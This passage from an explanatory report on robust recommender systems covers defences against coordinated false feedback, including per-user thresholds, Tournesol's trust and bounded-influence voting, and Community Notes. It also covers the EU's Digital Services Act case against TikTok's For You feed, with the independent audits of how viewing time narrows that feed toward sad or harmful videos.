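De Toni and colleagues propose setting each user's threshold from that user's own reactions, so that a coordinated group can spoil only its own members' feeds. Under the strongest attack, per-user thresholds raised nDCG by up to 0.3 points compared with a shared threshold and cut repeated videos by about 99%. On average, the system had to replace only about 1.5 of the 20 videos in each list.

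Separate thresholds also help when no one is acting maliciously. Some people press "Not Interested" because a feed is repetitive. With a shared threshold, their clicks make the filter stricter, which leads to more repeats and perhaps more clicks.

One drawback is that, by the formula above, the system needs at least 99 recorded reactions from each user before it can guarantee a rate of 1%, even if none was a flag. De Toni and colleagues suggest giving new users a preset threshold. People also benefit less from each other's warnings, since someone who never presses the button would eventually get no filtering. That is reasonable for matters of taste but less so for scams, which people may not recognise until others point them out.

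### How Tournesol turns comparisons into scores

Tournesol is an open-source platform where volunteers rate YouTube videos. It is meant to pool people's judgements without giving a coordinated group much power over the result. Lê Nguyên Hoang, who wrote the roadmap for robust alignment, founded the platform. A browser extension shows its recommendations on YouTube's home page. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues described how the platform works in *Tournesol* (2022) and later named the procedure Solidago.

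Contributors choose two videos and indicate, on a scale from −10 to 10, which one should be recommended more widely and how strongly they feel about it. This takes more effort than clicking and may put some people off, but Hoang and colleagues accept this because they expect more thoughtful answers.

The system then turns each person's comparisons into scores for the videos. It uses a generalised version of the Bradley–Terry model, whose basic form is

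P(prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A's score is 1 point higher than B's, the person should prefer A about 73% of the time. The model can also compare videos the person never judged side by side, such as A and C if the person compared both with B.

One person's scores may be more extreme than another's, or higher across the board. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, give an example with two people who agree completely but use different scales and have each scored only three of four items:

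| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | −3 | −2 | 0 | |
| Second person | | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Second person, halved | | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Second person, halved and lowered by 2 | | −2 | 0 | 1 |

Both people scored B and C, with a gap of 2 for the first person and 4 for the second. Halving the second person's scores makes the gaps equal, and then subtracting 2 makes the scores match. The full method compares each person's scores with those of many others and uses a robust average of these comparisons to set the scale. This limits how far one false account can stretch or shift someone else's scores.

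### Who gets a vote

Anyone can open a Tournesol account, so one person could open thousands. Allouah and colleagues cite a report that Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts in two years. Some online systems give more votes to people who supply computing power or money, but Hoang and colleagues object that this favours the rich.

Tournesol starts with email addresses. Contributors get a trust score of 0.8 if their address comes from an organisation that is unlikely to issue large numbers of fake ones, such as EPFL or the World Health Organization. Everyone else starts at 0 but can gain trust if other contributors vouch that they are real people with only one active account. Each voucher passes on

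0.8 · voucher's trust / (number of people vouched for + 5)

Suppose Ana has a trust score of 0.8 and vouches only for Ben, who uses Gmail. Ben receives 0.8 · 0.8/6, or about 0.11. If Ana vouched for ten people, each would receive about 0.04. No one's total can exceed 1, and accounts that vouch only for each other stay at 0.

Hoang and colleagues prove that a contributor's vouches can add at most four times that contributor's own trust to the system, even counting further vouches by the new accounts. If Ana were dishonest, she could create at most 3.2 units of trust, whether she spread it over ten fake accounts or a million. These trust scores help determine how much each person's vote counts.

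The process still depends on Tournesol's managers, who decide which email domains to trust. Contributors can also keep their ratings private, which protects people who criticise an employer or government but prevents outsiders from checking those ratings for manipulation.

### Mean, median and bounded influence

The last important step is to combine everyone's scores for a video. If 100 people rate it 70 and ten false accounts rate it 0, the mean falls to 7,000/110, or 63.6, but the median stays at 70.

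The median gives little protection when few people vote. If nobody else has rated a video, one false account decides its median. This matters on any large platform, where most items get little attention. Allouah and colleagues therefore add a pull towards a default score. If the default is 50, the combined score is the value of z that minimises

(z − 50)² / (2L) + Σ |z − rating|

The sum alone would give the median. The first term pulls the result toward 50. L is the most any one voter can change the result, and it is set to 1 in the table.

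| Ratings | Mean | Median | Regularised median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honest ratings of 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| The same, plus 10 false ratings of 0 | 63.6 | 70 | 70 |
| 5 honest ratings of 70 | 70 | 70 | 55 |
| The same, plus 6 false ratings of 0 | 31.8 | 0 | 49 |
| 1 false rating of 100 | 100 | 100 | 51 |

In the fourth row, six false accounts move the median by 70 points but the regularised median by only 6. In general, F false accounts can move the regularised median by at most F · L. Accounts with less voting power have proportionally less effect.

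Allouah and colleagues tested their full method, including scaling, on simulated data with 150 voters and 300 items. Setting the limit L to 0.1 made the results slightly less accurate than having no limit when all voters were honest, but more accurate when some were malicious. When voters had rated very few items, a simpler method did better, because too few voters had items in common to put their scores on the same scale.

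### What the protection costs

The third row of the table shows one drawback. Five people honestly rate a video 70, but it scores only 55. The video would need 20 such ratings to reach 70, or 200 if L were 0.1. New and specialised videos may never get that many ratings.

Tournesol is small enough for coordinated false feedback to matter. By August 2023 it had over 137,000 comparisons of more than 27,000 videos from over 7,000 contributors. Each comparison covers two videos, so the average video had appeared in only about ten. Chromeboard's *Tournesol Extension* (2026), a browser add-on listing, reports over 4,000 users of the Chrome version.

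A second drawback of the median is that it can leave out minority objections. Suppose the ten ratings of 0 come from real people, perhaps because the video ridicules a group they belong to. The median is still 70, though their ratings would have lowered the mean. Because the formula uses only the numbers, it treats ten sincere objections the same as ten false ones.

The example exaggerates this a little because all 100 other people gave the same rating. If their ratings were spread evenly between 40 and 100, the ten zeros would lower the median from 70 to about 67, which is about half as much as they would lower the mean. The median would be the same if the ten people had rated the video 30 instead of 0, because it depends on which side of the middle they are on but not on how strongly they object.

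Bounded influence also conflicts with the usual correction for unintended bias in logs, which gives extra weight to people whose reactions rarely enter the data. A dishonest user could exploit that extra weight. In the earlier film example, each rating from someone outside the fan base counted as ten people. If one of them falsely gave the film a 5 instead of a 1, the estimated mean would rise by 0.4, ten times as much as if the whole audience had rated it and each rating counted once.

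The method is also guaranteed to recover people's real preferences, but only when voters agree with each other, enough of them rate each item, and any two of them have rated some of the same items. Allouah and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that no method with bounded influence can guarantee recovery of a majority's preferences when other voters disagree. People normally disagree about what a platform should recommend.

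No formula can correct for who takes part, either. VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations* raised the problem of bias in crowdsourced ratings. Hoang acknowledged it but argued that crowdsourcing was still a sensible replacement for a system driven by advertising revenue.

### Requiring agreement across camps

Community Notes, the system X uses to add context to misleading posts, handles minorities differently. Users write notes and rate each other's. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In simplified form, the algorithm fits

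predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint · note's viewpoint)

The Community Notes algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings. It attributes support that comes from only one side to a viewpoint term, and whether the note appears depends on a separate quality term.

The effect is similar to averaging the two camps instead of all raters. In this invented example, 900 raters belong to one camp and 100 to the other:

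| | Helpful, larger camp | Helpful, smaller camp | Helpful, all raters | Average of the two camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 82% | 50% |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

An ordinary vote favours Note A, but the average of the two camps favours Note B. Under the average, the larger camp can't win by numbers alone, even if a thousand false accounts join it.

However, a rule based on agreement gives more power to false accounts in the smaller camp. If 50 such accounts, less than 5% of all raters, rated Note B unhelpful, its overall share would fall only from 70% to 67%, but the average of the camps' shares would fall to 58%. Tournesol's limit on each account's influence guards against this, whereas a rule based on agreement needs some other way to check that each camp's members are real.

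The rule also measures agreement rather than accuracy. If a correct note gets 95% approval from one camp and 25% from the other, its 60% average places it below Note B. Corrections on the most divisive subjects are therefore the hardest to publish, even without manipulation. The post also continues to spread while the system collects ratings from both camps.

The simplified rule has these weaknesses, but the real algorithm has additional safeguards. How often the weaknesses matter on X depends on how many raters coordinate and how evenly the camps are represented.

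### When coordination improves recommendations

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) studies users who coordinate to help others, unlike the attackers discussed so far. On TikTok, for example, some readers encourage each other to interact with books by marginalised authors because they believe the algorithm suppresses them. In a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 said they had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided doing so, to influence what other people saw.

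In the study's model, a recommender learns only the strongest patterns in people's ratings. Suppose 100 users want a popular book and nine want a niche one, and each person rates the preferred book 1 and the other 0. A pattern's strength is its singular value, which for these separate groups is the square root of the group's size, or 10 for the majority and 3 for the minority. If the system detects only patterns stronger than 4, it learns nothing about what the nine want and recommends the popular book to them too.

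Now suppose 20 people in the majority rate the niche book 0.8, even though they don't want it themselves. The weaker pattern's strength rises to about 4.3, so the system can detect it and recommends the niche book to the nine. The 20 still get the popular one because they rate it higher, and nobody is worse off. If the 20 had rated the niche book 1.2, the system would have classified them as fans and recommended it to them.

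Fedorova and colleagues prove that coordination can help in this way when the minority's tastes differ enough and the boost is within the right range. The platform can also gain, either because its recommendations are more accurate or because people interact more.

They also tested the idea with a language model trained to recommend young-adult books from GoodReads data. In the simulation, 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books added niche books to their histories. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Few real campaigns could recruit so many people, but smaller groups may sometimes be enough. De Toni and colleagues cite a simulation in which fans who controlled just 0.01% of a music recommender's training data greatly increased an underrepresented artist's visibility.

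A strict limit on influence could block such campaigns. The 20 readers in the example succeed only because their ratings change what the system recommends to other people, and bounded influence is meant to restrict that effect.

### Telling helpful from harmful coordination

The readers who boost a niche book and the users who press "Not Interested" on videos they don't object to are both misreporting their tastes, so honesty does not distinguish the two groups.

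Identity checks help against fake accounts but not against real people acting together. De Toni and colleagues cite research that found that hiring 100 real users to interact with a profile costs between $0.80 and $3.00. Hired users and volunteers acting for a good cause can both pass any test of whether they are human.

Detecting unusual behaviour has a similar problem. In their survey of robust recommenders, Zhang and colleagues list several measures that researchers use to find fraudsters. One looks for accounts whose ratings closely resemble each other, which could describe a network of bots or a book club. Another calculates, for each item a user has rated,

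|user's rating − item's average rating| / number of ratings the item has

and averages the results. Suppose someone who loves an obscure book gives it a 5, when it has four ratings and an average of 2. The result is 0.75. A false rating of 1 for a bestseller with 1,000 ratings and an average of 4 gives 0.003. The measure has a sensible purpose, because ratings of little-known items are easier to manipulate. But it makes a sincere reader with unusual tastes look 250 times as suspicious as someone attacking a bestseller.

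A more useful test is how coordination affects people outside the group. De Toni and colleagues found that harmful coordination gave other users worse recommendations, while Fedorova and colleagues define successful coordination as making some people better off and nobody worse off. A platform could test this by showing a boosted item to a small random sample of users who did not take part in the campaign and asking whether they were glad to see it. The average answer would be misleading, since only nine of the 109 readers in the example want the niche book, so the platform would need to look for a group within the sample that strongly welcomes the item. It would also need a separate check for popular falsehoods, which might easily pass this test.

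Campaigns to hide an item are harder to judge this way than campaigns to boost one, because other users see a boosted item and can reject it, but they can't react to an item they are never shown. When an item gets a sudden burst of negative feedback and doesn't appear dangerous, a platform could keep showing it to a small random share of users and wait for their reactions before demoting it for everyone.

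## TikTok's For You feed under the EU Digital Services Act

Honest behaviour can mislead a recommender, just as the deliberately false feedback in the previous section can. Someone may watch a string of videos about loneliness because they enjoy them, or because they are lonely and find it hard to look away. Both people may watch for equally long, so their viewing logs would look the same. The European Union is investigating whether For You, TikTok's main feed, harms the second kind of viewer by showing them more and more similar videos.

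The investigation falls under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that places extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. TikTok has over 200 million there, according to *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

### The preliminary findings

The European Commission, which enforces these duties, announced on 6 November 2026 that it had preliminarily found the feed in breach of the Act (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The more someone interacts with one type of video, the more similar videos the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image, and calls the result a "rabbit hole". According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), which quotes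 the press release at length, the Commission believes the system treats repeated watching or liking of such videos as a sign of interest.

The preliminary finding alleges two failings, one of which is that TikTok did not adequately assess how its algorithm could lead people into rabbit holes. Officials quoted by Martin (2026) in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* said the company had identified some of the problems itself but had not analysed them properly.

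The Commission also says TikTok's safeguards do not work well enough. TikTok uses a technique it calls dispersion to avoid recommending similar videos in a row, but the Commission says they still appear too often. Officials said that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. According to the Commission, this is because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over the user's choice.

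The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want and to stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations. It also wants controls that are easier to find and use, and regular tests of the algorithm. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026).

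In February 2026 the Commission had reached another preliminary finding against TikTok, set out in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). The two cover different risks:

| | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Compulsive use | Repeated exposure to one theme |
| Features | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, personalisation | Recommendations based on engagement |
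| Alleged gap in assessment | Ignored warning signs, such as minors' use at night and how often people open the app | Did not properly analyse how recommendations lead to rabbit holes |
| Safeguards said to be ineffective | Screen-time tools, parental controls | Dispersion, refreshing the feed, "not interested" |
| Changes wanted | Screen-time breaks, no infinite scroll after a time, a different recommender | Explicit preferences, no use of viewing time, better controls, regular tests |

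Fixing one problem would not necessarily fix the other, because a feed that stopped after an hour could still show only extreme dieting videos for that hour, and a varied feed could still keep someone awake until three in the morning. TikTok also rejected the February finding, calling it "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In a third preliminary finding, in July, the European Commission objected to the default settings of minors' accounts.

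None of these findings is final. TikTok can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, an advisory group. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, depending on the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach, according to IT-Online. Sources differ on whose turnover counts. Negreiro and Anaç estimate TikTok's at over €30 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about €1.8 billion. AsiaOne refers instead to the turnover of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Stokel-Walker cites a report that ByteDance hoped for sales of $186 billion that year, which would make the maximum about $11 billion. The case was still open in early December 2026, and a fine could come in 2027.

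### A feed that narrows over seven sessions

A small invented example shows how the alleged failure could arise. Suppose a new user sees 40 videos per session, and two of them (5%) are about sadness. The user is going through a difficult time and watches each sad video for 20 seconds, but every other video for 10. The system gives each theme a share of the next session equal to its share of viewing time in this one:

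next share = 20s / (20s + 10(1 − s))

Here s is the current share of sad videos. When s is 5%, the formula gives 1/10.5, or about 10%. The system now shows about twice as many sad videos, although the user likes them no more than before. The extra videos collect more viewing time, which raises the share again.

The table compares this feed with three others. The first caps sad videos at 20% of a session. In the second, the user presses "not interested" after session 3. This halves the ratio of sad videos to other videos once, but the system keeps counting viewing time. In the third, a prompt after session 3 lets the user choose more or fewer sad videos. The user chooses fewer, and from then on the system ignores viewing time for sad videos and halves the ratio every session.

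| Session | No safeguard | Cap of 20% | "Not interested" | Question that overrides viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 4 | 30% | 20% | 17% | 10% |
| 5 | 46% | 20% | 30% | 5% |
| 6 | 63% | 20% | 46% | 3% |
| 7 | 77% | 20% | 63% | 1% |

Without a safeguard, about 31 of the 40 videos in the last session are sad. The "not interested" button delays this by one session, because the user's viewing habits soon outweigh a single press. This result matches the Commission's description of the button, although TikTok's actual formula is not public.

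The cap works without any action from the user, which helps if they are too distressed to look for a setting. But it applies the same limit to everyone. Eight videos about dieting per session may be too many for someone recovering from an eating disorder and too few for a nutrition student. The cap also depends on the system recognising a video's theme. If the system identified only half of the sad videos, the cap would have no effect until session 5, when sad videos already made up 46% of the feed.

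Asking people what they want can distinguish between those whose viewing times look the same, since someone who enjoys melancholy songs can ask for more. But stated and actual preferences can conflict, and someone with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more weight-loss videos. A platform could therefore use the question to learn what people want and the cap to limit the damage when the answer is a poor guide.

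Removing viewing time altogether, as the Commission suggests, would also stop the growth in this example if the user liked both kinds of video equally often. That would be a major change for a short-video platform. Kuaishou, for instance, rewards its recommender mainly for watch time. Likes are also ambiguous, since people sometimes like a sad video to comfort the person in it.

### What independent audits have found

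Outside researchers usually study TikTok with automated test accounts. For *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) created 30 new accounts with US IP addresses and ran them for seven days in January 2026. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases expressing distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and the other half for phrases seeking help, such as "mental health advice".

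Each account then scrolled through 40 videos a day. A language model judged from screenshots and captions whether a video concerned mental health, and the account acted on that judgement in one of three ways:

| Behaviour | Viewing time | Share of mental health videos |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged | About 32 seconds for mental health videos, 7 for others | About 45% |
| Passive | 6 to 8 seconds for every video | About 16–20% |
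| Avoidant | About 7 seconds for mental health videos, 32 for others | About 11–13% |

The accounts never pressed "like" or followed anyone, so viewing time alone produced the difference between the groups. Their searches had little effect on the total. Among engaged accounts, those that searched for help saw more supportive videos than harmful ones, and those that expressed distress saw the reverse. Accounts that searched for help still received some potentially harmful videos, including a few about suicide and self-harm.

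These results support the Commission's account of the mechanism, with some limits. The engaged accounts watched mental health videos for more than four times as long as others, yet the theme levelled off at about 45% of their feeds. The invented example above, which used a ratio of only two to one, therefore exaggerates how far a real feed narrows. Much of that 45%, such as advice from professionals, was not obviously harmful or unwanted. Every account also searched for mental health terms on the first day, so it is unclear how much of the 11–13% was left over from the search and how much any new user would have seen.

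Feeds narrow around harmless subjects too. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) reports six runs in the summer of 2024 with test accounts that simulated an interest in gaming. Between 53% and 66% of the videos they received were about gaming, and 2–4% were about food. Most people would call that good personalisation. Such narrowing becomes a problem only when the theme harms the viewer, so a general measure of variety would not distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones.

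Saffari and Pierri (2026) found a weaker effect in a larger European audit, *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*. They collected 36,971 videos in France, Italy and Sweden with accounts registered to users aged 13, 16, 19 and 40. In April 2026 the accounts scrolled through the feed, searched for terms related to harmful content, and then scrolled again. Between 35% and 56% of the search results were harmful, compared with 9–44% of the videos in the feed before the searches. When the accounts scrolled again, the share of harmful videos in the feed returned to its earlier level.

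The two audits tested different signals, which may explain their apparent disagreement. Saffari and Pierri's accounts waited only half a second to a second before scrolling again, which gave the system hardly any viewing time to learn from. In the American study, exposure to mental health videos also fell sharply on the second day for accounts that did not linger on them. Together, the results suggest that a search alone has a brief effect and that watching related videos keeps the theme in the feed.

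Saffari and Pierri also measured a broader range of harms than the one that concerned the Commission. Their 13 categories of harm follow TikTok's own rules, and sexually suggestive videos were the most common category for every age and country. The Commission's investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day". The rate of rule-breaking videos therefore neither supports nor refutes the Commission's concern.

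### What test accounts can and cannot show

Test accounts are useful because researchers control what they do. If two groups of accounts start out the same and differ only in how long they watch certain videos, researchers can attribute a difference in their feeds to viewing time. A survey of real users could not separate the algorithm's effect from the effect of users' own interests as clearly.

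Test accounts can show that lingering on sad videos brings more of them, but not whether anyone feels worse afterwards. They also behave more consistently than a person, who might get bored after three such videos and stop. The accounts in the American study were new and ran for only a week, while many real users have years of history. Test accounts also can't show how many real people behave this way. If one EU user in 1,000 had a feed like the engaged accounts', about 200,000 people would be affected, but the audits don't estimate that share.

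The labels are another source of error, because both studies used language models to sort the videos. Saffari and Pierri's model had an agreement of 0.42 with human judgements, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Jamie and colleagues checked 100 videos by hand and found that their model recognised mental health videos fairly well but harmful ones less well. They reasonably point out that such errors matter less for comparisons between groups, provided the model makes similar mistakes in each group.

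*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) concludes that earlier audits of the platform are hard to reproduce and that their findings hold only for a short time. It describes an alternative in which real users request their own data under European privacy law and donate them to researchers. Donated data show what people saw, but not what they would have seen if they had behaved differently, and volunteers may not be typical users.

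Evidence of harm is weaker than evidence of exposure. *AutoLike* (2025) cites a survey of 78 TikTok users at an Italian centre for young people with eating disorders. Of these, 43% said TikTok had shown them unsolicited content that promoted eating disorders as a lifestyle, and 59% said TikTok content had lowered their self-esteem. These patients are the kind of users the Commission is worried about, but the survey had no comparison group and relied on their own impressions.

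TikTok is better placed to measure the effect. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, about a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The boy was in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. One case cannot show that the changes would have saved him. But if TikTok chose the group at random, comparing it with everyone else could show how much the changes reduced repetition, and perhaps whether they improved well-being. Such an experiment also leaves the control group without protection that the company already has reason to think they need.

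### Articles 34 and 35 as a test of robustness

Article 34 of the DSA requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, including risks to public health, minors and people's mental well-being. They must consider whether and how the design of their recommenders influences those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. A platform can therefore break the law by failing to assess these risks, even if every video it shows is legal.

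This resembles the aim of robust alignment, but it is much less exact than the test engineers use for a robust recommender. They set the limits in advance, and anyone can check whether the system passes.

The DSA names broad kinds of harm, the company works out how its system could cause them, and the Commission can reject the result. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok did this in its 2025 risk report. TikTok acknowledges there that repeated viewing of "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being even when the videos follow the rules. But it rates this risk as part of a single category that also includes extended use and social comparison. It rates the category as medium-high risk before safeguards and medium after them, and gives little information about what the feed shows people after they first watch a video on a sensitive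 theme.

A more basic flaw is that some of the evidence for the lower rating does not measure what the feed recommends. TikTok partly cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, but dispersion is meant for videos that do not break the rules. As Isola points out, one cannot tell from removals whether someone is still being offered a fifth video on the same theme. The report also measures user controls by how many people use them, not by whether their feeds change.

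Commission officials said they had obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They said they did not need the exact algorithm. This is plausible, because investigators can test how a feed responds to viewing time without seeing its code. The public cannot yet judge how strong the evidence is, since the Commission has not published the full results.

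Neither the law nor TikTok's report states how much repetition is too much. TikTok says only that it adjusts its tolerance "based on the latest information". A more exact test could require, for example, that sad videos make up no more than 20% of the feed for accounts that linger on them for a week, and that this share halve within a day of pressing "not interested". The share was about 45% for the engaged accounts in the American study, which suggests that TikTok would have trouble meeting the 20% limit, though a fair test would exclude supportive videos.

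Such a test should also measure the effect on the worst-affected users, not just the average effect. If the theme's share rose from 5% to 45% for one user in 1,000, the average across all users would rise by only 0.04 percentage points.

### Are the duties too vague?

Lawyers and platforms complain that companies cannot tell in advance what the DSA prohibits. The law firm Slaughter and May argues that past enforcement on addictive design is too limited to show which app features may be illegal. In a comment on the February finding, it also asks how platforms can comply while pursuing the legitimate aim of attracting users. TikTok has asked the Commission for guidance on the duties concerning minors' well-being, according to *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act*. Negreiro and Anaç report that civil society groups object to a lack of clarity, and that platforms' data do not always support the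 claims in their risk assessments.

The main argument for broad duties is that companies know their own systems best and can change them faster than lawmakers can amend a list of banned features. A rule written ten years ago against infinite scroll would not have covered a feed that learns from seconds of viewing time. Isola adds that effectiveness has a fairly clear meaning here, which is whether a measure reduces how often and for how long people receive recommendations that do harm through repetition. TikTok can hardly say the risk was unforeseeable, because its own report describes it.

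This addresses the complaint about what to look for but not the one about how much is acceptable. A company that cut the share of a harmful theme from 45% to 25% would have reduced the risk but still not know whether it had done enough. The Commission could publish guidance with a range of acceptable results, or require each platform to state its own limit before measuring.

Publishing the test itself is riskier. Officials said they keep their methods secret so that platforms cannot game them. If TikTok knew how the test accounts behaved, it could reduce repetition for accounts that behaved that way without changing other users' feeds, which would be an example of Goodhart's law. A regulator could avoid most of this problem by publishing the standard but keeping the searches, themes and viewing patterns secret and changing them regularly.

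The KIDS Act, a proposed EU law introduced in September 2026 and inspired partly by the TikTok investigation, is more specific. It would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. That is easier to check than a duty to reduce risk. But if the final text banned only sole reliance on these signals, a platform might comply by giving survey answers 1% of the weight in its ranking score and viewing time the other 99%, and a child's feed could narrow almost exactly as before.
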